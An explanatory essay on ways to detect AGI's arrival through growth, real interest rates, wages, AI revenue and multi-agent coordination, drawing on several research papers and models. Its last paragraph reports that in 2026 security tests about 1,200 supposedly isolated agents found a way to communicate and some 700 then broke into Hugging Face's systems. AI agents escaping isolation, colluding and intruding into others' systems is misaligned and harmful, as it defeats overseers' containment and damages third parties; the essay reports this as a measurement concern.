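China grew at nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades without AGI. It moved workers from farms to factories and copied technology from richer countries. The world as a whole has no richer economy to copy, so China's record doesn't show that world growth of 10 per cent is possible without AGI.

An economy can also grow fast after a war. If it loses half its output and regains it in seven years, it grows by more than 10 per cent a year but only returns to its earlier level. West Germany grew by about 8 per cent a year in the 1950s, partly for this reason. A test can exclude such recoveries by counting only output above the previous peak, as in Ben Moll's bet on explosive growth.

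Narrow automation is harder to rule out as a cause of fast growth. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's work is farming, and robots that can only farm take over all of it within ten years at almost no cost. If the farmers find other jobs and the country needs food and other goods in fixed proportions, output becomes 2.5 times as large. Combined with ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, that makes almost 12 per cent a year. Machines took more than a century to take over most American farm work, so growth never came close to that rate.

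Fast growth could be a definition of AGI, a necessary sign of it, a sufficient sign of it, or a goal. No case counts against using it as a goal, because a goal implies nothing about whether AGI exists. The table shows how the cases affect the other three readings.

| Case | Definition | Necessary sign | Sufficient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI stays in a laboratory | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| The law forbids AGI | Fails | Fails if the ban is worldwide | Survives |
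| AGI costs more than people | Fails | Fails, unless AGI has to be cheap | Survives |
| AGI came out last month | Fails | Survives with a time limit | Survives |
| China's decades of growth | Fails for one country | Survives | Fails for one country |
| Recovery after a war | Fails, unless only new peaks count | Survives | Fails, unless only new peaks count |
| Narrow automation of a huge industry | Fails | Survives | Fails |

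Strictly, no example can refute a definition, so someone who defines AGI by growth can always reply that the machine in the laboratory isn't AGI. But the same machine would then become AGI, without being altered, when a law changed or electricity got cheaper.

### Whether a definition should depend on use

Other definitions that depend on use have the same problem. Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* proposes that AGI exists once it makes economic sense to keep an AI agent running continuously. It calls this threshold irreversible, but a rise in the price of computing power could make running the agent continuously uneconomical again.

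*Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do, and does not consider its use. An "Emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, a "Competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and the levels continue up to "Superhuman". The paper rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging. Aguilera Briones notes that most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the Competent level.

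One of their principles is to focus on potential rather than deployment, so AGI must be able to replace human labour but need not have replaced any. If deployment were required, legal and social obstacles could prevent a system from counting as AGI whatever its abilities. A developer would also have to release a possibly dangerous system to find out whether it was AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, is further removed from economics. It defines AGI as AI that matches the mental versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests ten broad abilities that psychologists measure in people, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total can hide such a gap, because an AI with perfect scores on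 everything else would still get 90 per cent.

The main objection to both approaches is that an AI may do well on tests without being able to do real work. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) cites tests from 2024 and 2025 in which AI scored four times as high as human experts on two-hour research engineering tasks, but only half as high as the experts on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Anyone who saw only the two-hour results would have badly overestimated the AI's ability to do longer projects.

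Morris and colleagues partly anticipated the objection with another principle, that tests should resemble work people value even when such tests are hard to automate. But the objection concerns evidence and doesn't show that the definition should include use. The load a bridge can bear doesn't depend on how many lorries have crossed it, though a heavy lorry crossing safely is good evidence of its strength. Similarly, a trial at a few firms could show that an AI can do real jobs long before the whole economy used it.

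### GDP as a late signal

Even if AGI brought fast growth, the growth would show up late in GDP figures. Suppose AGI comes out in January 2027 and firms need two years to adopt it widely enough to speed up growth. The first estimate of American GDP comes out about a month after each quarter ends, so the first fast quarter would be reported at the end of April 2029. A single fast quarter can be a fluke, as the 4.3 per cent growth in the third quarter of 2026 may have been. A careful government might wait for a full year of fast growth, which would take until January 2030, three years after AGI arrived.

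Three years may be too long for a government that has to prepare for unemployment or write safety rules, or for a firm whose competitors started earlier. They need earlier signs, even if those are less reliable.

### Real interest rates

Financial markets react to what investors expect, so interest rates could move years before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of very advanced AI would raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and some will want to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarcer and interest rates rise. A standard formula for the real rate is

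$$r = \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is expected growth, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, δ is zero and γ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent.

This signal would be weak if investors thought AGI was possible but unlikely. Suppose they see a probability *p* that in 30 years an extra dollar will be almost worthless to them, because they will be either enormously rich or dead. They will pay a fraction *p* less for a bond that repays in 30 years, which raises its yearly return by about −ln(1 − *p*)/30. A probability of 50 per cent adds 2.3 percentage points, but a probability of 10 per cent adds only 0.35, which would be hard to distinguish from the effects of other things that move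 interest rates.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used low real interest rates as evidence against AGI. In May 2023 the real rate was 1.2 per cent for one year and 1.6 per cent for 30 years, and the paper called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. The one-year rate is poor evidence, because a one-year loan covers only the first of those years. The 30-year rate is more relevant, and it had risen to about 2.5 per cent by 2025. If AI were the only cause, the rise would imply a probability of about 24 per cent by the formula above. But heavy government borrowing also raises rates, so the probability could be much lower.

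Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada over periods of 10 to 20 years. Inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. But they define transformative AI as AI that raises world growth above 30 per cent a year or causes extinction, and the four countries experienced nothing close to either.

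Investors may also be wrong. In the post that first set out the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded from low interest rates that either advanced AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating it, but rates alone can't be used to tell which is true.

Other economists doubt that interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new and better products as well as more of the existing ones. If people expected AGI to bring a cure for ageing soon, for example, they might save more now to pay for it.

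Growth may also reach some people and not others. A worker who fears losing a job to AI has good reason to save, even if the economy is about to boom. The economist Caleb Maresca has built models with opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which richer households will control more of the AI labour, and interest rates rise before AGI arrives. In a later paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. A large rise in long-term rates would therefore be worth investigating, but low rates are weak evidence that AGI is far away.

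Share prices are even harder to interpret. Fast growth would raise future profits, but higher interest rates would make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction would lower share prices further.

### The price of cognitive work and AI revenue

If AI could replace lawyers or designers, the price of their work should fall well before the whole economy grew faster. Freelance platforms are a good place to check this, because clients there can switch to AI without reorganising a firm. According to Imas and colleagues, freelancers' earnings and the number of jobs fell on such platforms after AI tools appeared, and the remaining jobs were more complex.

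That shift towards complex jobs can make average prices misleading. Suppose clients post 50 simple jobs at 50 dollars each and 50 complex ones at 500, an average of 275 dollars. If AI takes over all the simple jobs, the average rises to 500 dollars. A better measure is the price of one fixed service, such as a standard contract, including the cost of checking the AI's work.

AI companies' revenue can also give an early warning, because it can grow many times over while still too small to affect GDP. In late 2025 this revenue was about a thousandth of what office and professional workers earned worldwide. If it tripled every year, it would be under 1 per cent of their earnings after two years, but about a quarter after five.

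AI can be capable and still earn little revenue, because competition lowers prices. High revenue can mislead too, because firms may be paying for experiments they will later abandon, and some of an AI company's customers may be start-ups spending investors' money. Revenue is most informative when customers keep renewing their subscriptions while cutting spending on human work.

### Wages and "minimal AGI"

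In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind model how AI would change firms, wages and employment. They stress that their results are not forecasts. Legg also co-authored *Levels of AGI*.

Their main example has fourteen workers: six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so the model measures its competence by the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores, which stays low if either score is low:

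$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. The coordinators score only 1 in each skill, but they help everyone else work together.

"Minimal AGI" is AI that, judged alone, at least matches the average person both in competence and in working with others. This is a much lower standard than the one in OpenAI's Charter. Minimal AGI isn't better than the best person at every task, and adding more copies to a firm eventually lowers the output of each copy. The average person's competence in the example is only about 1.7, so a good human team still easily beats minimal AGI.

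Minimal AGI nevertheless cuts pay. Firms can run as many copies as they like at a fixed cost, and competition between them lowers the price of what everyone produces by about a third. All fourteen people keep their jobs because their teams are still worth employing, but the lower price reduces their wages. Coders' and writers' wages fall by 30 per cent, from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' fall by 46 per cent, from 2.41 to 1.30. In a Substack note of November 2026, Alex Imas concludes that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before they appear in employment.

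Another example in the same paper shows how wages could fail as a warning. In it, workers already earn the least they would accept, so their pay can't fall. As AI improves, a firm employs fewer of them at the same wage until none are left. Real employers also avoid cutting pay, and may stop hiring instead.

Recent evidence fits that pattern better than it fits the prediction. The studies that Imas and colleagues cite found that employment of junior workers in exposed occupations fell by 7.7 to 19 per cent, mostly because firms hired fewer of them, while starting wages fell by 4.2 per cent. Pay and employment of senior workers held steady or rose. Hiring fewer beginners can raise average pay even if nobody gets a raise, so starting pay in particular occupations is a better sign than the national average. American hourly pay grew more slowly than output per hour in the year to the third quarter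 of 2026, but labour's share of income was falling long before modern AI.

### How well AI agents work together

Imas and colleagues think economic transformation depends heavily on whether AI agents, meaning AIs that carry out tasks on their own, can work together. A larger firm can divide work more finely, but its workers also spend more time in meetings and lose information whenever they hand work over. In the model, the size at which output per worker is highest is

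$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1 - \bar{y}_*} - 1$$

where *ȳ*<sub>*</sub> is the workers' average coordination score. At a score of 0.75 the best size is six workers, and at 0.95 it is 34. From a score of 1 upwards there is no best size, because each extra worker makes the others more productive. Above this threshold, a single giant firm staffed only by AI can supply a large market more cheaply than many small ones. Better coding or writing raises output at every size, but doesn't change the best size.

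Jobs could disappear suddenly as AI gets better at coordination. In one example, the AI's score rises gradually from 0.80. At about 0.85, firms run entirely by AI become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve coders and writers lose their jobs at once. An improvement that small might not show up on any existing benchmark, so Imas and colleagues want researchers to measure how much output rises when more copies of the same AI work on a problem.

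Early measurements they cite suggest that doubling the number of agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent, well short of the threshold. In other tests, teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, often because they lost information or worked against each other. Those failure rates date from 2025, and the estimate of the gain from doubling leaves out the time a team saves by working in parallel, which can be worth a lot to a customer.

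Such tests may also underestimate agents that cooperate on something other than their assigned task. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged 70,000 messages. Around 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown in coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs about how they would be graded and neglected their work. But the agents clearly coordinated to carry out the break-in, and a benchmark that scored only their assigned tasks would have missed that.
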